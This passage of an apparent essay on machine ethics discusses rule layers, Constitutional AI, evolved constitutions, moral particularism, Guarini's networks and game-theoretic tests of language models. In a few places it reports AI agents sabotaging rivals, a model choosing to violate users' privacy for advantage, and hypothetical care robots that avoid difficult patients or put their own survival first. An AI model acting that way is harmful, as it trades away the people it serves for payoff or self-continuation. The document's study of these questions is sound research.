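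- **Second duty, to respect her choice:** she does not take the tablet now.

The duties contradict each other, so Z3 will always find a conflict. But the language model may have created the conflict, because it is instructed to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible. The first duty could instead be that she takes the tablet today, and the second that nobody gives it to her against her will. Both could then be met if she changed her mind after an hour, so Z3 would find no conflict. Z3's logic is correct in both versions, but only the second lets the robot ask again later.

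*CPUNeSy* (2026), which tests this kind of reasoning on legal and medical problems, warns that a model can misread a contract or clinical note even when the later inference passes verification. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its language model turns a plain-English request into a formal statement, and the user sees the exact statement before the program applies it. A symbolic engine then works out the consequences. This would suit a hospital's rules, which a committee has time to review. It would be less practical for the facts of each refusal, because approving every translation could be as much work for a nurse as dealing with the refusal herself.

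### Written principles in training

Designers can also use written principles to train a large language model, as the AI company Anthropic does with the constitutions it publishes for its models. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two stages of this method, called Constitutional AI. In the first, the model learns from critiques written by a model. Typically, it drafts an answer, criticises the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it, then is trained to give answers like the rewritten one. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with rewards based on an AI system's judgements of which answers fit the principles better.

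Suppose the constitution forbids a care robot to hide a tablet in a patient's food. During training, this rule affects which answers earn a reward. Afterwards, the robot's decisions come from its weights, and no step in the program has to apply the rule. Training may make hidden tablets very rare, but it cannot rule them out. If the robots broke the rule once in every 10,000 relevant decisions, a hospital with 50,000 such decisions a year could expect five breaches a year. A guard with the same rule would block every breach that it correctly recognised.

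The constitution is also harder to amend than a rule layer, because changing the text doesn't change the weights until someone retrains the model. Jahn and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "flattening problem", because one function combines the agent's goals with its moral limits. Combining them hides the reasons for the agent's decisions and gives patients no specific rule to challenge. The limits may also fail in unfamiliar situations, and anyone who wants to check them has to check the whole function.

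A trained model may apply a principle sensibly where its literal wording fails. The ranked rules for the lifeboat left a child in the water because a volunteer who gave up his seat counted as someone thrown out. A language model trained on a principle of protecting life might distinguish the two. Designers can use both methods, with training for the many decisions that require judgement and a guard for the few actions that the robot must never take.

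### Evolving readable rules

Evolution can search for written rules as well as network weights. Kumar and colleagues tried this with six language-model agents on a six-by-six grid. The agents belonged to two teams, each gathering materials for a building project. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could improve its chances by sabotaging others.

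The candidates were constitutions, each a short list of rules in order of priority. A language model read records of what the agents had done and proposed changes to the rules. The search kept three populations of ten constitutions and copied the best ones between them every five iterations. The fitness function was

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of 0. Since the overseer eliminated four of the six agents, the highest possible score was 0.6.

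After 30 iterations, the best constitution had seven rules. The first required agents to deposit needed resources immediately, and the last barred them from attacking anyone unless attacked. It scored 0.556 on average. A constitution that required agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one written by Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.332. Agents spent 62.2 per cent of their actions on communication and other social behaviour under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, compared with 0.9 per cent under the evolved rules.

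The large gain came entirely from productivity, because evolution had found better instructions for delivering wood and stone. The evolved rules and the helpful, harmless and honest rules produced the same survival rate and no conflict, so the gain does not show that the evolved rules were more ethical. Anyone who reads the two rules on violence can see that the evolved one was weaker, because it allowed retaliation while the human-designed constitution banned all attacks.

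In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) used the same search in a game where six players each receive 10 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so each player gets 15 tokens back if everyone contributes everything. The evolved rules told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less.

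The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75 without changing the evolved rules. The rules still required players to contribute all their tokens, which now turned each player's 10 tokens into 7.5. The table compares the scores with those of agents that had no constitution and agents that voted on their own rules.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents vote on rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
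| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The voting agents had an advantage because they knew the new multiplier and the researchers did not repeat the evolutionary search. But machines often have to work in conditions that differ from training, and the evolved rules went from best to worst when the multiplier changed. Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving an initial set of rules and then letting the agents amend it, which is possible because the rules are in words. Anyone who knew the new multiplier could see what was wrong with a rule to contribute 10 tokens every round.

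People still have to read evolved rules before agents follow them. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes a search that updates the constitutions of two rival groups in turn. In one setting, the search scores one group's rules only by how badly the other group does. Such a search could produce rules that are readable but malicious.

### Which layer prevails

Rule layers depend on the learned parts of the system for their facts. Suppose 1,000 confused patients refuse a heart drug, and a network mistakes 50 of them for lucid. A rule that accepts refusals from lucid patients will then wrongly accept those 50 refusals, because its logic is valid but its premise is false. Charisi and colleagues think learned components are probably unsuitable for critical systems, even when they handle only low-level tasks such as perception, because they behave like black boxes.

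Purely symbolic robots also have to turn measurements into facts, so removing the network does not solve the problem. A hybrid at least lets people test the recognition separately. Doctors can check whether the network identifies confused patients correctly without first agreeing on how the robot should respond to a refusal.

The rules can also allow for doubt. A robot might accept a refusal only if the network is at least 95 per cent confident that the patient is lucid, and otherwise call a nurse. If the network's confidence matched its accuracy, at most about one in 20 accepted refusals would come from a confused patient, but the robot would call nurses needlessly more often. Some evidence also suggests that combining methods can reduce mistakes. According to Jahn and colleagues, researchers who added symbolic reasoning to the moral language model Delphi made its verdicts more consistent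 and more robust in scenarios designed to mislead it.

Designers also have to decide which layer takes priority when the two disagree. If the rules always do, the robot will follow them even when their wording clearly doesn't fit the case, but if the learned layer can overrule them, the rules no longer guarantee anything. In GRACE, the guard can overrule the trained agent, and the moral advisor can change the rules. Alcaraz lets a human operator switch norms on or off but, because an attacker could do the same, suggests making the most sensitive norms impossible to override.

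A hospital could let either layer block an action, so that the care robot acts alone only when both agree and otherwise calls a nurse. This would protect patients from many mistakes that only one layer makes, though not from a false fact that both rely on. It also requires an available person and enough time to wait for them. An aircraft whose brakes have failed has neither, so its designers must decide in advance which layer overrides the other.

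## Whether moral judgement can be learned from cases without rules

A hospital that lets a neural network make some of a care robot's decisions relies on the network to learn moral judgement from examples. Howard and Muntean also rely on this kind of learning when they put cases before principles. Philosophers disagree about whether even people learn morality this way. Generalists think principles are the best way to understand morality, and particularists deny it.

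In this dispute, "principle" can mean either a standard, which explains why actions are right or wrong, or a guide, which helps someone decide what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), "buy low and sell high" may explain success in the stock market, but it is a poor guide for an investor, who gets more help from advice to diversify. A robot that judged well without consulting any rules would not need a guide, but a standard might still explain why its verdicts were right. Generalists make a similar point about grammar, which has rules even though a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical.

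### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of a radical form of particularism, starts from the claim that whether a fact is a reason for or against an action depends on other facts about the situation. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it on one occasion, a reason not to make it on another, and no reason at all on a third. Its humour can count in favour if the audience will enjoy it, and counts for more if the mood is unduly sombre. If the remark is offensive, its humour may not count at all.

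Moral reasons seem to behave in the same way. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* gives the example of returning a borrowed item, which is usually good, but not if you learn that the lender stole it. For the care robot, a patient's request is normally a reason to do what she asks. But if she asks for her heart tablet because she has forgotten that she took it an hour ago, her request is no reason to give her another, and it may be a reason to call a nurse.

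Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. He contrasts it with atomism, the view that a feature that counts in favour of one act must count in favour of every act that has it. W. D. Ross took an intermediate position in 1930. He thought that some kinds of conduct, such as showing gratitude, always have something in their favour, but he saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Dancy also rejects the principles that Ross kept.

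Generalists can respond by writing the exceptions into the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a rule that killing is wrong except in self-defence. On one reading, Kant did something similar with happiness, which counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with his supreme moral principle. So reasons can depend on context and still follow rules. Dancy replies that if reasons are holistic, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness were simply pleasure without malice, a principle equating the two would be no accident.

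A small neural network can contain a reason that changes sides. Suppose a joke suits a party and a solemn remark suits a funeral, but not the other way round. The input for humour is 1 for a joke and 0 for a solemn remark, and the input for the occasion is 1 for a funeral and 0 for a party. A hidden unit gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The network approves the remark if this total is above 0:

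total = humour + occasion − (2 × hidden unit) − 0.5

At the party, a joke scores 0.5 and a solemn remark −0.5. At the funeral, the scores are reversed. Humour raises the total by 1 at the party and lowers it by 1 at the funeral, as Dancy describes. But a short rule, "match the mood of the occasion", describes what the network does. The network shows that a machine can learn a reason that counts for an act in one setting and against it in another, and that such a reason can still follow a rule.

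### Whether a learnable pattern is a principle

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that moral judgement responds to patterns in the facts. In their example, someone changes her verdict on an act as she learns more about it. She first learns that the act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. Later she finds out that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again.

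Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out how they use such responses against particularism:

1. People learn a moral word such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which the learners have grasped.
4. So wrong actions share a pattern that someone could in principle describe in non-moral terms, however complicated it is.

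The particularist can answer with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games. Tennis and chess are both games, but there may be no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities. Jackson and his colleagues reply that games would still share a pattern of the form "has feature 1, or feature 2, or feature 3". Tsu accepts that this would be more than a list of every existing game. The three features might settle whether something invented tomorrow is a game, which a list of known games could not do.

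Tsu still thinks the argument fails, because there are other explanations of how people learn a concept. One comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose work Dancy used. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin, which suggests that they compare each animal with a typical bird rather than look for a property all birds share. John Horty's work on default reasoning offers another. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The learner has grasped a generalisation with exceptions and knows when to set it aside.

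John McDowell's explanation depends on a shared way of life. In Tsu's example, an adult in colourful clothes dances for his aged parents. Someone who grew up in Chinese society may recognise this as filial piety, but an outsider could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still have no idea why they are called filial piety.

These explanations help the particularist less when the learner is a machine. A program that compared each case with a typical wrong action and applied a cut-off would not need a feature common to all wrong actions, but its programmer could still write down the comparison and the cut-off. Any trained network is a finite list of weights together with instructions for using them, so if one can judge moral cases correctly, a finite pattern is enough to do so.

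The pattern is not necessarily a moral principle. Moral functionalism describes a function, M, that maps complete descriptions to verdicts. Most generalists agree with particularists that M is not a principle, because it may contain much irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A printout of a network's weights has the same problems.

In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Marcello Guarini calls a principle "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. His extreme example of an unsurveyable principle fills a thousand encyclopaedia volumes. He calculates that the 200 million lines of code in one version of the Debian operating system would also fill about a thousand volumes, and computers run it without difficulty. At the same rate of 200,000 lines per volume, a language model with 7 billion weights, printed one per line, would fill 35,000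 volumes. A machine could therefore exactly follow a pattern too long for any ethics committee to discuss.

A machine can also learn from cases by *transduction*, which goes straight from known cases to the particular new cases that need a verdict, without forming a general pattern first. Suppose a care robot has records of 200 refusals with a nurse's verdict on each, and five patients refuse tablets tonight. A transductive method tries to get those five right and doesn't need an answer for every possible refusal. According to *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005), statistical learning theory shows that this can work better than generalising first, so it can be reasonable to judge a case without accepting a general principle, even tacitly. Whether people do this is a difficult empirical question. An ordinary trained network does not, because its weights, once fixed, determine a verdict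 for every possible input.

### Guarini's networks

Generalists had argued that a radical particularist could not explain how anyone acquires moral concepts. Dancy answered them in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), and suggested that neural networks might show how people acquire these concepts. A network uses rules for adjusting its weights, but these aren't moral rules. Guarini followed this suggestion by training a network on short descriptions of killing.

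Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes Guarini's experiment, in which a neural network learned from 22 cases. If Jack killed Jill and innocent lives were saved as a result, the label was "permissible". If he killed her and made a lot of money, it was "impermissible". Guarini then gave the network another 38 cases, and it was relatively good at classifying them.

Wallach also mentions that the network could become biased in favour of one sex if the training cases did not have Jack and Jill performing exactly the same actions. The remedy is to include both versions of every case, as Guarini usually did. The designer then builds in the principle that men and women deserve the same verdict for the same act by choosing the training cases, without programming it as a rule.

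Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that a network might be able to classify non-trivial cases without moral principles, but that reclassifying them was more problematic. People reclassify a case when they change their verdict after comparing it with another one. Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion can prompt such a change. She imagines that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. If you may disconnect yourself, she argues, then abortion after rape may also be permissible, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another.

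Someone who rejects the comparison might say that disconnecting the violinist only lets him die, while abortion kills. She is claiming that killing counts against an act in a way that letting die does not. Guarini calls such a claim a contributory principle. It makes a feature count for or against an act without settling the final verdict. An exceptionless principle against killing, by contrast, would make Jack's act wrong regardless of any other facts about it. Howard and Muntean report that Guarini's network needed no exceptionless principles, but that he argued contributory ones are central to reclassification. Thomson's example illustrates his point, because nobody can explain why two similar cases deserve different verdicts without saying which difference counts.

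In a later experiment, published in 2013, Guarini looked for contributory principles inside a network. The network had eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, and it read each case one phrase at a time. Another 24 units stored the state of the hidden units after each phrase, so the network could take earlier phrases into account. Its vocabulary covered two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

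He used four kinds of case to find out how it treated killing and escape from an imposed burden, the feature the violinist and abortion cases share. For one of them, he replaced the action with a meaningless input.

| Case | Network's verdict |
|---|---|
| One person kills the other, with no motive or consequence given | impermissible |
| One person does something meaningless to the other and escapes an imposed burden | permissible |
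| One person allows the other to die and escapes an imposed burden | permissible in all 33 test cases |
| One person kills the other and escapes an imposed burden | impermissible in all 33 test cases |

The obvious interpretation is that killing counts against an act, escaping a burden counts in its favour, and the killing outweighs the escape. But a committed holist could say that killing to escape a burden counts against the act as a whole, and that neither part contributes anything separately.

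Guarini's reply relies on the 24 hidden units, whose values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end of the direction in which the cases differed most. Self-defence, escape from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

Guarini also measured how close one case of killing to escape a burden was to each group, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely each group is spread. For example, suppose a case lies 4 units from the centre of the permissible group, whose members typically lie 4 units away in that direction, and 2 units from the centre of the impermissible group, whose members typically lie only half a unit away. The case is 1 typical spread from the permissible group and 4 from the impermissible one, so it counts as closer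 to the permissible group. Guarini's case was also closer to the permissible group, although the network's final verdict was "impermissible". He thinks escape from the burden outweighed killing in the hidden units, and the weights leading to the output then reversed the balance. Treating the case as an indivisible whole would not explain why it lay so close to the permissible ones.

The principles Guarini found are weak, since each fixes whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how strongly. His example is planning, which may make a killing worse when bank robbers plan to shoot the staff, and less bad when an army planning its defence takes care to obey the laws of war. He places his view between Dancy's and a thorough generalism.

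Guarini's training method may have encouraged this result. He trained the network to give a verdict as each phrase arrived, because some networks could not learn the cases when given a verdict only at the end. This lets a network learn how each added phrase changes the verdict, which is close to teaching it what the phrase contributes. The result also depends on how the cases are labelled. A network trained on cases where joking is right at a party and wrong at a funeral would learn that the same reason can count for an act in one setting and against it in another. Guarini has therefore shown that one network's verdicts make sense in terms of contributory principles, but a network trained on different cases might not have such principles.

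### Who chooses the features

Choosing the vocabulary for these cases already brings in part of a moral theory. Suppose Jack promised Jill last week that he would protect her. A past promise is neither a motive nor a consequence, so Guarini's 2013 network cannot represent it. Jack's act therefore gets the same verdict with or without the promise, a result that a simple consequentialist would want but Ross would reject.

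Some of the inputs already contain a person's judgement, as the bribery flag in the lifeboat data does. Whoever describes people as "innocent" or a burden as "imposed" must have decided who was to blame and what it is fair to ask a person to bear. Guarini doubts that anyone could state in short, purely non-moral terms which promises are permissible. For instance, Habib may promise to take Jasmine to a parade because he is her father, but a stranger should ask her parents before promising her this.

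Designers who write rules also choose which facts are morally relevant. GenEth can only weigh the duties on its list, and the ranked lifeboat rules did not allow for a volunteer. So the objection does not favour symbolic methods, but it does weaken the claim that a network learns morality from cases alone, since a person chooses the morally relevant facts before the learning starts.

A language model seems to avoid the objection because it takes ordinary sentences as input. Its designers don't have to create a special input for promises, and a user can add Jill's age, her consent or anything else that might matter.

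Whoever describes the case then chooses the features. One nurse may write that a patient "refused her tablet", while another writes that she "asked to wait until the dizziness passed". Both may be accurate, but only the second gives the robot a reason to come back in an hour. Unlike Guarini's network, the model can ask for more details, but it must first recognise that something is missing.

Training on ordinary language also makes it harder to tell what a model has learned from cases. The training text contains stories about theft and its consequences, but also the sentence "do not steal" and arguments about when stealing is excusable. If the model judges a new theft correctly, it may have generalised from the stories, applied the rule, or both. A fair test of particularism would need a model trained on text without moral principles, and removing every principle from human writing would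 be very hard.

Delphi, a moral language model released in 2021, learned from nearly 29,000 times as many human annotations as the 59 training cases in Guarini's 2013 experiment. Wallach had wondered whether larger samples would remove the biases that small networks pick up. More data should help with accidental gaps, such as a case that features Jack but not Jill, but it will not remove a prejudice that most annotators share, because each new batch of annotations will contain it too. Adding symbolic reasoning made Delphi more consistent, which suggests that the verdicts alone had not taught it to treat like cases alike.

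### Agreeing with people, giving reasons and acting

A machine that agrees with people about most cases may do so for poor reasons, or may fail to act on its verdicts. Agreement is easier to measure than reasons or actions, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose researchers write 100 moral cases in four different wordings each, and a model gets 90 per cent of the 400 right. It could have got ten cases wrong in every wording and the other 90 entirely right, or it could have got 40 cases wrong in one wording each, which would mean that its verdict on those 40 depends on the wording.

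A good test must also include small changes that should alter the verdict. "The nurse gave the patient the tablet she had requested" and "The nurse gave the patient the tablet she had refused" differ by one word but describe very different acts. A model that labelled every act wrong would give the same verdict when a case was reworded, and only pairs like this would reveal the fault.

A system can agree with people's moral judgements without being able to give reasons for them. Guarini's first network classified cases fairly well but, as Wallach notes, could not deduce a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts. Guarini thought that more developed moral agents would need to be able to do this. A language model can give a rationale when asked, but we need separate evidence to show that the rationale had anything to do with the verdict.

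Testing how a machine acts requires giving it a task beyond answering questions. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, a philosophical dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. A reinforcement learning agent moves around a grid towards a goal and can pull levers or push people on the way. The task reward covers the agent's speed, success and survival. A separate score measures how well its behaviour fits a ranked list of norms.

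In one of these worlds, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, switch the trolley to a track where it kills three, or push one bystander in front of it to save the five. Rosen and colleagues use two norms, one against personally harming someone and one in favour of minimising deaths. The higher norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. If the agent always makes the same choice, their formula gives these scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

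| What the agent does | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switches the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Pushes the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Pushing the bystander is the best action under one ranking and the worst under the other. So the score measures how well the agent follows a ranking, which the designers have to choose first. The large weights can also make the agent's choice look unimportant to someone who sees only the scores. If avoiding personal harm ranks first, switching the trolley saves two lives but improves the score by only 0.002.

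Rosen and colleagues report that the methods they tried for making reinforcement learning safe had key limitations in such dilemmas. This shows that an agent may not follow a norm even when the norm is stated precisely and violations are penalised. The agents were learning to follow explicit norms, so the result isn't evidence for or against learning without rules.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested whether language models would act morally at a cost to themselves. In one scenario, the model plays the head of a technology company and chooses each month between training data that respects users' privacy and data that violates it. A rival company makes the same choice. If there are 100 new users in a month and at least one company respects privacy, the company gains this many of them:

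| | Rival respects privacy | Rival violates privacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Company respects privacy** | 50 | 25 |
| **Company violates privacy** | 75 | 30 |

The exception is the bottom right cell, where both companies violate privacy, watchdogs notice, and the total falls to 60 users. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because violating privacy still brings a company more users whatever its rival does, but both companies do better if neither violates privacy than if both do. The researchers also used a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared fund. They gave each game three moral settings: privacy, honest reporting under a contract, and environmentally safe production. A neutral version had no moral setting.

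The opponent either always cooperated or always defected. Half of the set-ups ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. This made 32 set-ups, and the researchers ran each one five times per model. They gave the models no explicit goal. The table shows how often each model cooperated, or what share it contributed, as a percentage. The last column shows its payoff as a percentage of the range between the worst and best it could have earned.

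| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral settings | Payoff, moral settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 83.5 |
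| Qwen-3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 91.5 |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral setting, so the moral descriptions affected the models' choices, though not reliably. The privacy instructions used the words "privacy-violating", so the models did not have to discover the moral problem themselves. In one response, GPT-4o wrote that violating privacy could be strategically advantageous, and chose to do it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

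Extra reasoning before the answer did not obviously help. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 both cooperated less than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and Qwen-3 cooperated least of all. A model that reasons more carefully about a prisoner's dilemma may be more likely to find that defection gives the higher payoff.

Backmann and colleagues count cooperation as the moral choice even when the opponent always defects. This seems right for privacy, because users suffer regardless of what the rival company does. It is more doubtful for the contract, since many people would think it fair to stop sharing earnings with a partner who lies about his own every month. Over ten rounds, an agent that cooperates first and then copies its partner would score 100 per cent against the cooperator and 10 per cent against the defector, an average of 55. Only three of the nine models scored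 higher across the moral settings, but a lower score could reflect a fair-minded response to a cheat as well as greed.

Each model in the table cooperates less in the moral settings than the one above it and earns a higher payoff. A company that chose the model with the highest payoff would have picked Qwen-3, which cooperated least.

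## What evolution selects for when it trains an agent

An evolutionary algorithm selects agents by their scores in every generation, so it can favour uncooperative ones, as a company that chose agents by payoff would. Howard and Muntean hope the process can develop moral dispositions. Sceptics expect it to produce whatever the fitness function rewards, which may have little to do with morality. Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral", and added that greed may be essential to evolution.

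### Agreement, success and survival

Fitness can measure an agent's agreement with human verdicts, its success among other agents, or its survival.

Howard and Muntean's networks learn from human verdicts, although Stenseke finds their definition of fitness ambiguous. Selecting networks for agreement with human verdicts produces networks that reproduce those verdicts, including the mistakes. Suppose nurses label 1,000 refusals, and 40 labels are wrong because the nurses too readily believed patients who sounded confident. A network that judged every case correctly would match only 960 labels, and it would be replaced by a network that had learned to trust confident patients as the nurses did and matched all 1,000.

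If fitness depends on success among other agents, evolution selects for whatever behaviour succeeds against the rest of the population. Suppose a hospital counts how many tablets each robot persuades patients to take, and copies the software of the robots with the highest counts. Robots that explain patiently may do well, but so may robots that hurry to the easy patients and leave the difficult ones to the others.

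Designers can also reward an agent only for staying in operation. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a project in which agents evolve in virtual environments with survival as their only stated objective. On a hospital ward, selecting for survival would favour a robot that kept its battery charged and avoided patients who might knock it over. The robot would help patients only if doing so kept it running, for instance if the hospital scrapped robots that nurses complained about.

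Survival can matter even when nobody rewards it directly. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent faces new trade-offs if it must stop when its resources run out. A robot with an empty battery delivers no tablets, so selection for deliveries would also favour robots that recharge in time.

### Cooperators that win tournaments

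In his 1992 book *Artificial Morality* (not Allen, Smit and Wallach's paper of the same name), Peter Danielson argues that people make morality and that it is rational. He built "moral robots" to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In these games, the moral robots did better than amoral competitors.

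A small tournament illustrates how this can happen. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Four programs play, and each can tell how the others will respond to it:

- The trusting program always cooperates.
- The defector never does.
- The conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it.
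- The reciprocal cooperator does the same, except that it exploits programs that would cooperate whatever it did.

Each program plays every other program and a copy of itself.

| Program | Against trusting | Against conditional | Against reciprocal | Against defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
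| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The conditional and reciprocal cooperators both beat the defector, because it can't get from them the 5 points it gets from the trusting program. But the reciprocal cooperator wins only because it also takes 5 points from the trusting program. If evolution copied the winners, this exploitation would spread until no trusting programs were left, and the conditional and reciprocal cooperators would then score the same. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) also considers these two kinds of cooperator, and treats the prisoner's dilemma as a model of a contract.

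Danielson built the programs, so their success is evidence that moral strategies can prosper, but not that evolution would produce them. The result also depends on the programs being able to predict one another. A conditional cooperator that could not recognise a defector would lose as badly as the trusting program does.

### Robots that share food

Evolution has produced a kind of altruism from random starting weights. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A network with 33 weights controlled each robot. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and another determined whether the robot shared its food. A robot earned c points for each item it kept and nothing for each item it shared, but sharing an item gave b points to the other seven robots,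 divided equally.

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton proposed that altruism spreads when

rb − c > 0

Here c is what the altruist loses, b is what others gain, and r is their genetic relatedness. Waibel and colleagues controlled r by cloning robots. In a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, r is about 0.75, because on average three quarters of what a robot shares goes to others with its own genome. If c = 1 and b = 2, the genome loses 1 point by sharing and gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so sharing spreads. If r is 0.25, it gains only 0.5, so selfishness spreads.

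The researchers combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). Under each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Altruism always became common when r was greater than c/b, and stayed rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, robots kept sharing about half their food, as they had at the start, though this varied widely between populations.

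Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even in a condition where sharing gave the others 100 times what the sharer gave up. A patient does not carry a care robot's genome, so under Hamilton's rule no benefit to her, however large, would by itself cause helping to evolve. The designer has to include her benefit in the robot's own score. Relatedness is more useful for making robots help one another, since a hospital could fill each team with copies of the same network.

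Whether robots evolve to cooperate also depends on what rewards they can get alone. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reviews an experiment with groups of ten robots that pushed tokens to a wall. A large token needed at least two robots to move it and gave every member of the group 1 point. A small token gave 1 point to the one robot that pushed it. With only large tokens in the arena, all 20 populations evolved to cooperate. When both sizes were available, unrelated robots specialised in small ones. A large token was worth ten times as much to the group but no more to the individual, and it was harder to move. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that related robots pushed large tokens even though this lowered their own fitness.

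People also help strangers who may later return the favour, but selection may seldom produce this kind of exchange. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compared robots paired with clones of themselves with robots paired at random. Over 500 generations, the clones evolved to help each other often. Unrelated robots helped less often than they would have by accident, which means they actively avoided it. These robots could not remember the past, so they had no way to repay a favour, whereas Danielson's moral robots had the necessary abilities built in.

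### Moral types among language-model agents

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated moral evolution with agents that could remember, talk and judge one another. The language model GPT-5-mini controlled eight prehistoric hunter-gatherers, two of each moral type:

- Selfish agents care only about themselves.
- Kin-focused agents also care about their relatives.
- Reciprocal agents care about others who show similar moral concern.
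- Universal agents care about everyone.

The agents could gather plants, hunt together, share, rob, fight and reproduce. Children inherited their parents' type. A type counted as surviving if at least one member was alive at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
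| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in four. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival. They also think having to judge others puts an agent at a disadvantage. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost useful partners. Universal agents helped everyone, so they did not need to judge whom to trust. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another because each expected no help from the other.

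There are too few runs to support fine distinctions between the types. In the baseline, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. Zhou and colleagues write that universal agents lead when communication is limited, but in that setting reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two.

The simulation has selection but no mutation, so it can only show which of four ready-made characters lasts. A prompt told each agent what to care about, and GPT-5-mini had already learned from human writing how generous and selfish people behave. The researchers say that each agent's behaviour follows from its instructions, and that only the fate of the population emerges from the simulation. The results therefore support the view that cooperative agents can compete, but they are not evidence that cooperation would evolve in agents that started without it.

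### Gudmunsen's argument for evolving moral agents

Evolution might be useful even if it is an unreliable way to produce good conduct. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that it is the most promising route to real moral agency, in a stronger sense than machine ethicists usually intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be generally responsible for its actions. It does not have to be conscious.
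2. An agent can be responsible only if it is autonomous.
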